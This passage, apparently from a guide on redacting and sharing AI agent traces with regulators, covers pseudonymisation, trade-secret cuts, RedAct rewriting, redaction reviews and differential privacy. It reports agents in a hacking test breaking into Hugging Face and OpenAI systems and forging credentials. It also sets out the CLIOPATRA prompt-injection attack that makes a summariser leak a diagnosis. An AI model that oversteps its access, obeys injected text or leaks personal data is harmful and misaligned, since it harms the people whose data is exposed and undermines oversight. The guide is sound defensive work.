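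A company should therefore test detectors on its own traces. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tested OpenAI's free detector on 32 test sets and found that it beat Presidio on every set labelled for personal data but failed on non-Latin scripts. A smaller model trained on 100 to 500 labelled examples could outperform it on synthetic text. Labelling a few hundred traces is reasonable for a company that expects to share logs more than once.

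### Details that identify someone without a name

Finding every name would still leave descriptions that point to one person. In the test on 143 interviews by Wen and Li, models still identified 62.0% of people on average after software had masked the names. The researchers also tried several stronger defences:

- Rewording the masked interviews lowered the rate to 45.9%.
- Removing the most revealing phrases from the original interviews lowered it to 35.1%, although this changed only 2.64% of the text. A small model had learned to find such phrases from records of earlier attacks.
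- Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%. Some models noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and named the right person anyway.

Removing identifying phrases is the best choice for a trace, provided that the company marks each gap and describes what it removed. Replacing them with invented details would put false information into evidence, and rewording them could change what the agent appears to have thought.

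Telling an overseer's own AI tools not to identify anyone is a weaker safeguard. When Wen and Li gave models this instruction, the average success rate at identifying people fell to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name through web searches.

Tool results need the same care as the agent's search terms. Duan and colleagues found that models could correctly guess 24.54% of users' attributes from tool names and results without the search terms, well above their score with no trace. The models also guessed more from longer traces than from very short ones, so a company can protect users by leaving out steps unrelated to the overseer's question.

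### A procedure for cleaning traces

1. List every identifier and the forms it can take. A company can search for its customers' actual names, e-mail addresses and account numbers, which is more reliable than asking a detector to guess what might be a name. It still needs a detector for people who are not in its database. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, tested 12 anonymisation tools and found an average re-identification risk of 44% when identifiers had their standard form and 69% when they did not. A method in which one model attacks the text and another rewrites it was very effective when it had an exact list of what to hide, but less so with a generic list.

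2. Decode the trace before searching it. This includes web addresses, base64, attachments, and names that the software has split between two fields.

3. Replace each person with one pseudonym throughout a run. A person's name, e-mail address and account number should all lead to the same pseudonym, or one customer will look like three. The company can calculate it as HMAC(K, run number + customer number), where HMAC is a standard function that scrambles text using a secret key, K. Without the key, an outsider cannot turn a list of customers into pseudonyms and look for matches. Including the run number gives the same customer a different pseudonym in each run.

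4. Share comparisons instead of values wherever a comparison would answer the question. "The search used the requester's postcode" is as useful to the regulator as the postcode.

5. Remove exact counts and times, or make them less precise. Digests of original files should go too, unless the overseer needs them. Xu and colleagues suggest testing digests that change with each run.

6. Attack the result. The attackers should include a program that decodes text and has the full customer list, a language model, and a person who knows something about one of the customers. The company can run the model on its own computers, because two of the five strongest set-ups in Wen and Li's tests used models that anyone can download. It should be careful about giving the model web search, since the queries would send customers' details to an outside service.

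7. Check that the overseer's question still has an answer. Someone who has not seen the originals should try to answer it from the cleaned traces, and a second person should try independently.

If an attack succeeds, the company should remove more and repeat both tests. If the readers cannot answer the question, it should restore the smallest piece of evidence that would help.

### Cleaning the 60 failed runs

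With the 60 comparison runs, the company has 120 traces to clean. Ana's would change as follows.

| Part of the trace | Original | Regulator's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ana Lima asks for her last three invoices and mentions her separation and her lawyer | C-17 asks for C-17's own recent invoices. [Family and legal details removed] |
| First search | Ana's account number, then a timeout | C-17's account number, then a timeout |
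| Reasoning | The account search failed, and surname and postcode should be enough | Unchanged, since it names nobody |
| Second search | "Lima" and a postcode | C-17's surname and postcode, with no account number |
| Result | Three of Andre's invoices, with his address and bank details | One or more invoices, all belonging to C-42, who has the same surname and postcode as C-17 |
| Final action | An e-mail to Ana's address with the three invoices | An e-mail to C-17 with C-42's invoices |
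| Timing | The exact date and time of each step | Seconds since the run began, and whether the database was slow at the time |

The regulator can still follow the whole error, from the failed account search to the e-mail. It cannot see that Ana's marriage ended in March or how many invoices she wanted, details her husband might recognise.

Andre would have a different pseudonym in the trace of his own request, so the regulator could not connect the two traces. But the regulator also could not tell whether two failed runs exposed the same person. If it needs to know how many people were affected, the company can supply the total.

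Software can do most of the replacements, but a person should read all 120 traces. If each trace named two people outside the customer database, such as a husband and a lawyer, a detector that found 95.1% of names would miss about 12 of the 240. At ten minutes per trace, the reading would take 20 hours. Reading all 50,000 runs would take more than 8,000 hours, which is another reason to share only pseudonyms from most of them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a collection of failed agent runs, also used automatic filtering followed by manual inspection of every trace before release.

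For the attack, the company could ask an employee to play Ana's husband and use what he knows to try to find her trace among the 120. If the company has cleaned the traces well, many will look like hers.

For the last test, two employees who have not seen the originals could receive the 120 traces in random order. They should be able to separate the 60 failed runs from the 60 successful ones and explain what the agent did differently, or conclude that only luck separated them. If they can't, the regulator won't be able to either.

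The regulator still has to trust that the company's software compared the customers correctly. A bug could give Ana and Andre the same pseudonym, which would make a failed run look successful. If the regulator draws its 40 raw traces at random from these 120 and finds no such mistakes, it can be 95% confident that no more than seven of the 120 contain one.

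## Withholding trade secrets and security details

The regulator's copy of Ana's trace no longer names any customer, but it still shows how the company's agent works. A competitor could copy the order in which the agent uses its tools, how it handles tool failures, any formulas or thresholds it applies, and the rules in its system instructions.

A developer can also use chain-of-thought traces to train its own model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, which is known as distillation. This takes hundreds or thousands of traces, so 60 failed runs would be of little use to a rival, but a month's log of 50,000 runs could be very useful. However, even a single trace can reveal a formula or a threshold.

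### Credentials and unfixed flaws

An attacker would search agent logs for passwords and unfixed flaws. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent found credentials for the site and later designed an upload that made the site's server share unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using the same method. Logs of such an attack would show readers how to repeat it.

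The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including master keys, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an article by the IT company noze. JFrog later fixed nine flaws in its package store, which the agents had misused, and the official records credit OpenAI researchers with finding eight of them. A trace that described such a flaw before the fix could have helped someone attack other companies running the same software.

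A password or other credential that still works should never leave the company, not even in the raw traces that a few vetted officials read in a secure room. An overseer may need to know which system a password opened, what permissions it gave and whether the agent used it, but does not need the password itself. A label such as "KEY-3: customer database, read-only" is enough, provided the same label replaces the same password everywhere.

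The company should also cancel every credential it finds before it shares the traces, in case it missed a copy. Cancelling passwords would not have been enough in the July incident, because the agents found material for signing credentials and used it to make themselves a new administrator's pass, as noze describes. A company therefore has to replace its signing keys too. Attackers also target overseers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents, disclosed on its *Updates* page that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in 2026, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

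An unfixed flaw needs different treatment because it may be the cause the overseer is looking for. The company could say at once that the flaw exists and how serious it is, show the technical details in the secure room, and keep them out of any published findings until the software's maker has released a fix and users have had time to install it. Outsiders already handle such details. In October 2026, for example, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

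System instructions, thresholds and reasoning can be both trade secrets and evidence. The regulator in the invoice case needs to see any instruction about matching account numbers, but not the refund limit.

### Rewriting a trace to hide the method

A company could try to avoid this conflict by rewriting a trace to show what the agent did but not how. In *RedAct* (unrelated to the detector test of the same name by Vats and colleagues), Xu, He and Fung (2026) built and tested a system that does this to protect the add-on skills that teach an agent a specialised job. Their test set has 75 long tasks and 154 skills across seven fields, including chemistry, finance and software security.

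RedAct uses the private skill files to identify what to hide, so only the skill's owner can run it. A language model reads the task and the skill files and lists the formulas, constants, thresholds, tool choices and checks that a rival could reuse. A person merges duplicates, such as two wordings of the same ten-second limit. A model then rewrites the agent's side of the trace, replacing each listed item with a general description. The rewritten trace must keep the number and order of the steps, the evidence of tool use and the final answer. RedAct rejects it if the steps don't line up with the originals or the final answer has changed.

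In one task, the agent had to find out whether a lake was warming and why. The raw trace includes the names of the statistical methods and the start of the agent's scripts. In the rewritten trace, the agent creates "a Python script" for a trend analysis, runs it and reports the same result.

### How much of a skill the traces passed on

To measure the leak, Xu, He and Fung gave the traces to agents that had never seen the skills. They tested three ways of reusing the traces: a single model wrote a new skill from them, several models drafted and revised a skill, or the agent received the most similar traces as examples. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted the tasks five times under each condition, and a program checked how many steps they got right.

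Without any skill, the agents passed 68.0% of these checks on average. With the original skill they passed 76.5%, so the skill was worth 8.5 percentage points. The share of that benefit which a trace passes on is

(score with the trace − score with no skill) ÷ (score with the original skill − score with no skill).

A skill that one model wrote from raw traces raised the score by 5.5 points to 73.5%. That gain is about 65% of 8.5 points.

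| How the agents reused the traces | Score with raw traces | Benefit passed on | Score with rewritten traces | Benefit passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes a skill | 73.5% | 64.7% | 67.5% | −5.9% |
| Several models revise a skill | 73.7% | 67.1% | 66.3% | −20.0% |
| Similar traces serve as examples | 71.8% | 44.7% | 65.5% | −29.4% |

Agents given raw traces therefore gained between 44.7% and 67.1% of the skill's benefit. The negative figures mean that agents given rewritten traces did slightly worse than agents given no help.

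The list of protected items provided most of the protection. When a model rewrote the traces without the list, Claude Opus 4.6 still got 51.6% of the benefit from a skill that one model had written from them. With the list, its result fell below the baseline.

Rewriting the traces gave the least protection on the hardest tasks, where secrets are probably most valuable. On the 17 hardest tasks, the original skills raised scores by 12.2 points, and a skill that one model wrote from rewritten traces still raised them by 4.8. That is 39% of the benefit, down from 53% with raw traces. The other two methods fell below the baseline on these tasks. Giving a model more examples also helped it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52.5% of all the tasks with eight rewritten traces, compared with 49.8% with none and 57.5% with eight raw ones. Newer models may well extract more from the same text.

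One reason is that 29.4% of the listed items survived the rewriting. The lake example suggests that this happens because RedAct rewrites what the agent wrote but leaves much of what the tools returned. The rewritten trace no longer mentions factor analysis, the method the agent used to find the cause of the warming. But a tool result still contains a table headed "Loadings Matrix", which a statistician would immediately recognise as output from factor analysis.

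### Watermarks that show later reuse

RedAct can also plant watermarks, which are small behaviors that a model picks up if someone trains it on the traces. One makes the agent check its software version before starting work, and another makes it exclaim something like "Eureka!" after an error. Each watermarked trace also has a set phrase in the user's request. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it a task containing that phrase and checks for the behavior.

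Xu, He and Fung trained two small models on 2,033 traces, with watermarks in up to 30% of the suitable ones. At the 30% rate, habits that did not depend on earlier steps appeared in 93.6% to 100% of test runs, compared with at most 1.9% before training. Habits that followed a tool result or an error appeared in only 16.4% to 32.2% of runs, but never appeared before training.

Anyone who notices a watermark can remove it, and the researchers treat a match as evidence of reuse, not proof of ownership. They also tested only models trained on the traces. If a rival instead had a model write a skill from the traces, the skill might not reproduce the habits.

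### What a rewritten trace can no longer prove

The researchers used a program to check how much of the audit evidence survived. Final answers, tool names, file paths and required data fields remained at 91.0% to 96.6% of their original level. The number of tool calls and the length of the traces stayed within 10% of the originals.

Two people also rated 50 rewritten traces for their usefulness in an audit, and the average score was 6.48 out of 10. A 7 or 8 means the main workflow is clear but some details are missing, while a 5 or 6 means a reader can roughly tell what the agent did but cannot locate a particular error. The average falls between these two bands, which is a poor result for traces meant to support an investigation.

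The study did not test fault diagnosis from the rewritten traces, unlike the wrong-customer experiment, in which a program had to diagnose a fault. The 3,783 traces in the test set come from successful runs, so the study provides little evidence about whether rewriting preserves the evidence of a failure.

A rewritten trace cannot prove which command the agent ran, what threshold it applied or what reasoning it wrote, because a model has replaced original text with its own. Readers also can't see where the model changed the text, because RedAct tells it to write as an ordinary assistant would and to avoid words such as "REDACTED".

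The watermarks are worse, because they add steps that never took place. One inserts a check of the computer with an invented result. Another inserts a sentence beginning "I verified that" after a tool result. These additions would give an auditor false evidence that the agent had checked its work.

In the invoice case, the company might list its rule for matching customers as a trade secret. A rewriting model could then change "surname and postcode should be enough" in Ana's trace to "I'll look up the customer another way". The trace would still show two searches and an e-mail in the right order, but it would no longer show what caused the error.

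RedAct's list of protected items is still worth using, since a company has to identify its secrets before it can remove them. In the copy it gives regulators or auditors, the company should mark each cut, briefly describe what it removed and leave out the watermarks. The rewritten log is better suited to public release, where readers mainly want to see the kind of work an agent does.

### Who checks the company's cuts

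Marking a cut does not reveal whether the company made it to protect a secret or to hide a mistake, and a cut can do both. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, and recommended clearer criteria for its danger thresholds. When METR described how OpenAI had followed up, it mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR (2025) disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI had it remove this reference because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The request may have been routine, but it removed evidence of how the company had responded to criticism.

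A similar review of METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 removed some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, among other details. In reply to a reader's question, Sato listed the cuts and wrote that none had affected the evaluation's conclusions or tone. A list like this helps, but readers still have to trust whoever wrote it.

Anthropic went further in October 2025, when it published a report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It gave METR both the full and the redacted version and asked for public comment on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four criteria, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applied the same four to a report on Claude Opus 4.6. These reports are a company's arguments about its models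 rather than traces, but the criteria suit traces just as well.

| Criterion | METR's question | Its answer in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company cut, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Does METR agree with the stated reasons? | Broadly. Four cuts cited intellectual property, though one of those passages was only commercially sensitive. One cited public safety, and METR would have added operational security |
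| Balance | Do the cuts weigh the company's interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Did any cut matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | The cut text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Materiality is the most useful of these to an outsider, because a reader can tolerate cuts that make no difference. When a cut does matter, the company can often summarise what it removed without revealing the details. In 2025, METR considered two sets of cuts material, both about how Anthropic's newer models differed from earlier ones, and recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The final report said that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in computing used for training, but didn't give the figure.

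These criteria apply only to text that a company wrote and then cut. Anthropic also privately gave METR information that was never in Anthropic's report, and METR did not judge whether the report should have included it. Some of this information led METR to drop or soften its objections, so readers cannot fully check METR's reasons.

Anthropic reviewed METR's document before publication in March 2026. As a result, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about changes in training. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, a power that METR wants to remove from future agreements. The veto matters more than the rewording because favourable reviews are weaker evidence if a company can suppress unfavourable ones.

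### The redaction summary statement

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the full report of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack, opens with a short "redaction summary statement". It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the investigators. In return, it could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of their work. The two sides tried to agree on how the report would describe each cut. For example, a footnote explains a limit on quoted reasoning. The statement covers any cuts they could not agree to describe. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the report mention it, the investigators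 could not honestly have printed the statement in that form, and readers would have known that something important was missing, though not what.

The reviewers' statement only works if they have seen the originals, the company cannot edit it, and they are willing to change it when necessary. Even then, it does not cover records that the company never showed them.

### The case for secrecy and the case against company control

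Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic did so to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the passages cut in 2025 would plausibly have helped competitors, and thought publishing them would have done little for transparency or safety, or even caused some harm. The RedAct results support the commercial argument, since agents recovered about half or more of a private skill's value from raw traces alone. Companies also give much of this access voluntarily, and may stop if each investigation exposes their secrets.

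Critics object that a company gets credit for an independent investigation even though it chooses the investigators, limits their questions and edits their report. Investigators who object too strongly may not get another invitation. The critics would prefer something closer to an air-accident inquiry, in which a public body has a right to the evidence and publishes its own findings.

METR's account of its work at OpenAI gives the critics some support. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But it acknowledges that it was aware it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

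The critics are right that a company can protect its secrets without having the final say over cuts or the power to block a report. It only needs to be able to propose cuts. A regulator with legal powers can read the original first and hear the company's claims of secrecy afterwards. California and New York already require developers to describe and justify what they cut from published safety documents, but an outsider still needs to read the original and judge whether the cuts are justified.

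### A redaction record for Ana's trace

Suppose Ana's trace is one of the 40 the regulator picks at random to read in raw form. Two officials compare the redacted copy with the original, which has had only its live credentials removed. Their record of the redactions might look like this.

| Item | Reason for the cut | Who saw the original | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database password in the first search | Live credential | Nobody outside the company, which has cancelled it | None. A label shows which database it opened and with what permissions |
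| Server address in the timeout error | Security | Two officials, in the secure room | None. The copy still shows that the search timed out |
| Refund limit and signs of fraud in the system instructions | Trade secret and risk of fraud | Two officials, in the secure room | None. The missing lines say nothing about matching accounts |
| Description of the search tool | Trade secret | Two officials, in the secure room | Material. The tool accepts searches without an account number, and the copy must say so |
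| Family and legal details in Ana's request | Privacy | Two officials, in the secure room | None |

The company should fill in the item and the reason for withholding it, and the officials should fill in the rest. The search tool is the entry worth disputing. Its description shows that the company's design allowed the mistake, so the regulator cannot blame the model's choice alone. The company has to disclose that fact, but it can keep the tool's other workings secret.

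No official will see the originals of the other 80 traces, so their records should list the effect on the conclusion as "not checked." The regulator can still compare how much the company cut from the 60 failed runs with how much it cut from the 60 comparison runs, which used the same instructions and tools and hit the same kind of timeout. If the company removed twice as much from the failed runs, the officials should ask to see those originals as well.

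## Sharing statistics or synthetic logs instead of real ones

Even a well-cleaned trace describes something that happened to a real customer. A company could instead keep every trace to itself and share either statistics about the whole log or a synthetic log, a set of artificial traces that software generates to resemble the real ones. Either could cover all 50,000 runs in the invoice case without showing anyone Ana's message, but neither records what happened in any particular run.

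### How Clio turns conversations into summaries

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out what people use its Claude models for without having staff read their chats. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted help with.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are similar.
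3. Another model looks at a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. The system sorts the groups into broader categories, so that "writing assistance" might contain a group about dark comedies.
5. Analysts explore the categories on an interactive map.

Clio is designed to protect privacy at several points. It instructs the models to leave out private details when they answer the questions and when they describe a group. It drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information, including details that would identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees.

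To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private data. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which nobody could have recognised from a single conversation.

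### What outside researchers could learn from the summaries

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and tried it with outside researchers. In a pilot described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote their own questions for about 250,000 conversations. They received only descriptions of groups of conversations and the share of conversations in each group. Anthropic's staff read every description before the teams saw it, and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.33% of them, according to the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

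Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description had copied some of the project's distinctive wording.

Accuracy was a bigger problem in the pilot. The results depend on how a researcher words a question, and nobody can check a strange answer by reading the conversations. The outside groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. But people use WildChat more casually than Claude, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real data.

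Anthropic warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if it is asked what the model did wrong and can't answer "nothing". Anthropic also says that two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and it strongly advises against using the groups to measure how often a harm occurs.

These limits matter in the invoice case, where Ana's run would probably be grouped with thousands of invoice requests that went well. The regulator could instead have a model judge, for each run, whether the agent sent someone else's documents. But if the model wrongly flagged 1% of the 49,940 runs without this error, it would raise about 500 false alarms, far more than the 60 real errors. A program that compares account numbers would do this job better.

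Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of 250,000 analysed conversations. That is about five conversations, so a few labelling mistakes could double or halve the figure. It therefore supports little more than the claim that such requests are rare.

### Attacks on usage summaries

A summary that quotes users is unsafe. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted artificial e-mail addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 invented conversations. When summaries included example messages, planted strings leaked into those for 50 of the 52 groups of conversations that contained any. Dropping groups of fewer than 25 conversations and masking recognisable patterns eliminated the leaks but removed 41% of the groups. The masking software used patterns that matched the planted strings, so this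 result is weak evidence that it would catch private details written in ordinary sentences.

Clio does not quote users, but an attacker may be able to make its models reveal what someone wrote. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz demonstrated this in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) on a copy of Clio they ran themselves. Their attacker knows the age, gender and one symptom of someone who asked a chatbot about an illness, and wants to learn the diagnosis.

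The attacker writes a message mentioning those details and submits 49 copies. Clio's software tends to group the copies with the target's chat because they are about the same thing. If the minimum group size is 50, Clio publishes the group only if it includes the target's chat. The message also instructs Clio's first model to pass the text on unchanged and the second to mention the disease in its description.

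Annamalai and colleagues mixed artificial medical chats with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. When their copy of Clio used Claude models, the attack found the right disease for 39% of the targets. A model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22%. A more cautious version, which gave an answer only if a disease appeared in the matching description, answered for 17% of the targets and was right every time. With Qwen models, which Clio's instructions were not written for, this version answered for 65% and was almost always right.

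The researchers ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, partly because they contained no names. In another test, the attack extracted secret access keys from 56% of artificial coding chats, which is a concern for anyone who plans to summarise agent logs.

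The attack works less well on large collections. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms got an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know when a study was sampling conversations or what question it covered, and the planted messages would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could know the timing and the question. The Imperial team worked only from the published results, so its audit did not test this.

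Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for its own service, but weaker for a company with 50,000 customer-service runs a month. If such a company summarised every run, an attacker could be sure that none of their messages would be left out by sampling, and 49 messages would be easy to send. Agents also read web pages and e-mails written by strangers, who could hide instructions in them.

### Differential privacy

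Statistics can also expose individuals. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if Anthropic withholds the high-frustration category because it is too small, anyone can subtract to find that one user was highly frustrated. The attack on the 2010 census applied the same kind of arithmetic to millions of people.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to results before their release. Suppose D is the company's log and D′ is the same log without Ana's run. Let M be the procedure that produces the published result, including its random noise. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set of possible results E,

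Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

and the same holds when D and D′ swap places. In other words, no result can be much more likely with Ana's run in the log than without it. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and some methods set it to zero.

With a budget of 1, e^ε is about 2.7. If Ana's husband thinks there is a 50% chance that her run is among the errors counted, seeing the published figure could justify raising that to at most 73%. This limit holds whatever else he knows and however good his software is. Masked traces have no such limit, because a better model may later identify people in them.

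The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism. The company takes the true number of errors, 60, and adds a random number z from a distribution with the density

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|)

This curve peaks at zero and falls equally on both sides. Removing Ana's run would lower the true count to 59 and shift the curve by one, which changes the likelihood of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε. If one person could change the result by Δ instead of 1, the company would need to replace ε with ε/Δ, which spreads the noise more widely.

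The noise stays within t of zero with probability 1 − e^(−εt). Setting that probability to 95% gives t = ln(20)/ε, or about 3 when the privacy budget ε is 1. For a true count of 60 errors, the published figure would therefore fall between 57 and 63 in 95% of releases, a range too narrow to change anyone's conclusion about the agent.

The same noise would make a small count useless. If two of the 60 errors involved customers in one village, the published figure would fall between −1 and 5 in 95% of releases. It would round to zero or less about one time in nine, and to four or more about as often. A reader could not tell whether the village had a problem, and that uncertainty protects the two customers.

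| Privacy budget (ε) | Most that one run can change the odds | Noise on one count, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | Within 75 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | Within 30 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | Within 3 |
| 5 | 148 times | Within 0.6 |
| 10 | 22,026 times | Within 0.3 |

These figures assume that one person can change the count by no more than one. That is true of Ana, who made one request, but perhaps not of Andre. Ana's run failed because the database contained his invoices, and his own request may have failed as well, so removing him could lower the count by two. Giving him the same protection would take twice as much noise, about 6 in either direction. If the agent had sent his invoices to several neighbours, protecting him would take even more noise.

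### How repeated questions spend the budget

Each answer reveals a little more, so the budgets of separate answers add up. If the company answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise and a budget of 1 each time, the regulator could average the answers and would almost certainly get exactly 60. The total budget would be 100, which is too large to protect anyone. The company should answer once and repeat that answer if asked again, because repeating it reveals nothing more.

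If the regulator has ten questions and the total budget is 1, each question might get 0.1. The noise on each count would then stay within about 30, so the company could easily publish the 60 errors as 40 or 80. The regulator should decide which figures matter most before asking for any.

A table uses less of the privacy budget if each customer appears in only one row. The company could publish the number of errors for each day of the month using a single budget of 1, because removing Ana's run would change only one day's count. But 60 errors over 30 days is an average of two a day, and each day's count would carry noise of up to about 3, making the table almost useless to readers.

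Officials can use the exact count in the regulator's own investigation because they have a duty of secrecy. The noise is needed only in what the regulator publishes or in answers to outsiders who have no such duty.

### Urania and Google's image study

Google researchers have built a version of Clio with this kind of guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds noise when it groups the conversations and again when it measures each group's size, and it drops groups that look too small. For a sample of the conversations in each group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The software adds noise to the keyword tallies, and another model writes a summary from the top keywords alone. That second model never receives the conversations, so a planted message cannot make it repeat someone's words.

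Urania's privacy protection removes detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on the same public chats. With the loosest privacy setting, Urania covered 72.3% of the topics the copy found. With the strictest, it covered 7.8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting used a total privacy budget of about 5 (lower is more private). AI judges preferred Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time, but gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5 for how well they described the conversations.

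Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, with privacy budgets of 25 and 50, which are too large to guarantee much privacy. With Claude models and a budget of 25, the cautious attack was right 48% of the time when it gave an answer, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary, so the attacker could no longer trust what it found.

A much smaller budget can work when there is a lot of data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. The researchers kept the total budget for all the published figures together to 0.04 and looked at no images or individual prompts, yet they could still describe about 800 groups of uses, such as designing restaurant menus and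 turning photos into oil paintings. The noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests. Noise of 75 hardly matters in a count of 100,000, but it could hide all 60 errors in the invoice case.

The privacy guarantees in both studies cover a single conversation rather than all of a person's conversations. Someone with 100 conversations in Google's sample would have a weaker guarantee, equivalent to a privacy budget of up to 4 instead of 0.04. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) offers an option that can protect all of a user's conversations together by limiting how much each user contributes to the results. Deployers of agents whose customers return often should choose that option.

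### Synthetic census files and checks against real data

Statistical agencies have long offered artificial records as another substitute for confidential ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* page describes a file that imitates a household survey linked to tax and benefit records. The Bureau keeps the structure of the real file but replaces its values with ones from statistical models. It has also released a synthetic version of its confidential database of American businesses.

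Researchers could write and test their programs on these synthetic files using a server at Cornell University, then ask the U.S. Census Bureau to run the same programs on the real records and return the results after a privacy check. In 2012 the Bureau offered this service for free, as resources permitted, and guaranteed nothing about results that had not gone through it.

Stanley and Totty (2024), who both work at the Bureau, ran the same analyses on the synthetic survey file and the confidential one in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* to check the accuracy of the synthetic results. In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, they suggest that synthetic data could be good enough for many purposes, and that rerunning the code on real data could settle remaining doubts about accuracy.

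Synthetic records can reproduce each column accurately and still lose the connections between columns. Census researchers who tested synthetic methods on survey data found that the methods lost some relationships, including those between different types of health insurance. This should worry a regulator, because the invoice error comes from the connection between a database timeout and a search by surname.

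Rerunning code also takes staff time. In July 2024 the Bureau announced a new process for access and checks, and warned that requests might take longer at first while it set up users. A company that offers this service to overseers would need people to run the programs and review the output, as OpenSAFELY does for health records. The answers come from real data, so they also count towards any privacy budget.

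### How often synthetic and real answers agree

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) produces a synthetic table from conversations and measures how often the table gives the right answer. It starts with the questions that analysts want to ask. A model works out which attributes those questions need, such as the topic and the type of request, then lists categories for each attribute and assigns every conversation to them. Software then takes noisy tallies of the categories and their combinations and generates artificial rows that match those tallies.

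With a budget of 1, the table gave the right answer to 63.0% of factual questions about WildChat, compared with 45.3% for the best rival method and 6.0% for Urania. On a set of artificial chats, SHIP scored 71.3% and Urania 3.3%. The comparison favours SHIP because Urania is designed to explore broad themes, not to answer detailed questions, and because the correct answers came from categories with the same three-level structure as SHIP's.

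A privacy budget of 10 did not improve the WildChat result, which was 58.7%, so much of the error probably comes from how the model sorts conversations, not from the privacy noise. A table that is wrong more than a third of the time can help an overseer decide what to look into, but it cannot support a finding against a company.

SHIP also failed to recover the order of topics in conversations that moved from one subject to another. Chen and colleagues found that even with a budget of 10, the synthetic table contained too many short sequences and missed the long ones. This happened because SHIP treated each complete sequence as a separate category, and few conversations shared the same long sequence. Agent traces could pose the same problem, since a run of 30 steps may follow a path that no other run took.

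### Synthetic traces of agents

*Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) describes two main ways to create artificial agent traces. A developer can run a real agent in a real environment, which takes a lot of resources but gives authentic results. The developer can instead have a model imitate the environment or write the whole trace, which takes few resources but may fill the trace with invented details.

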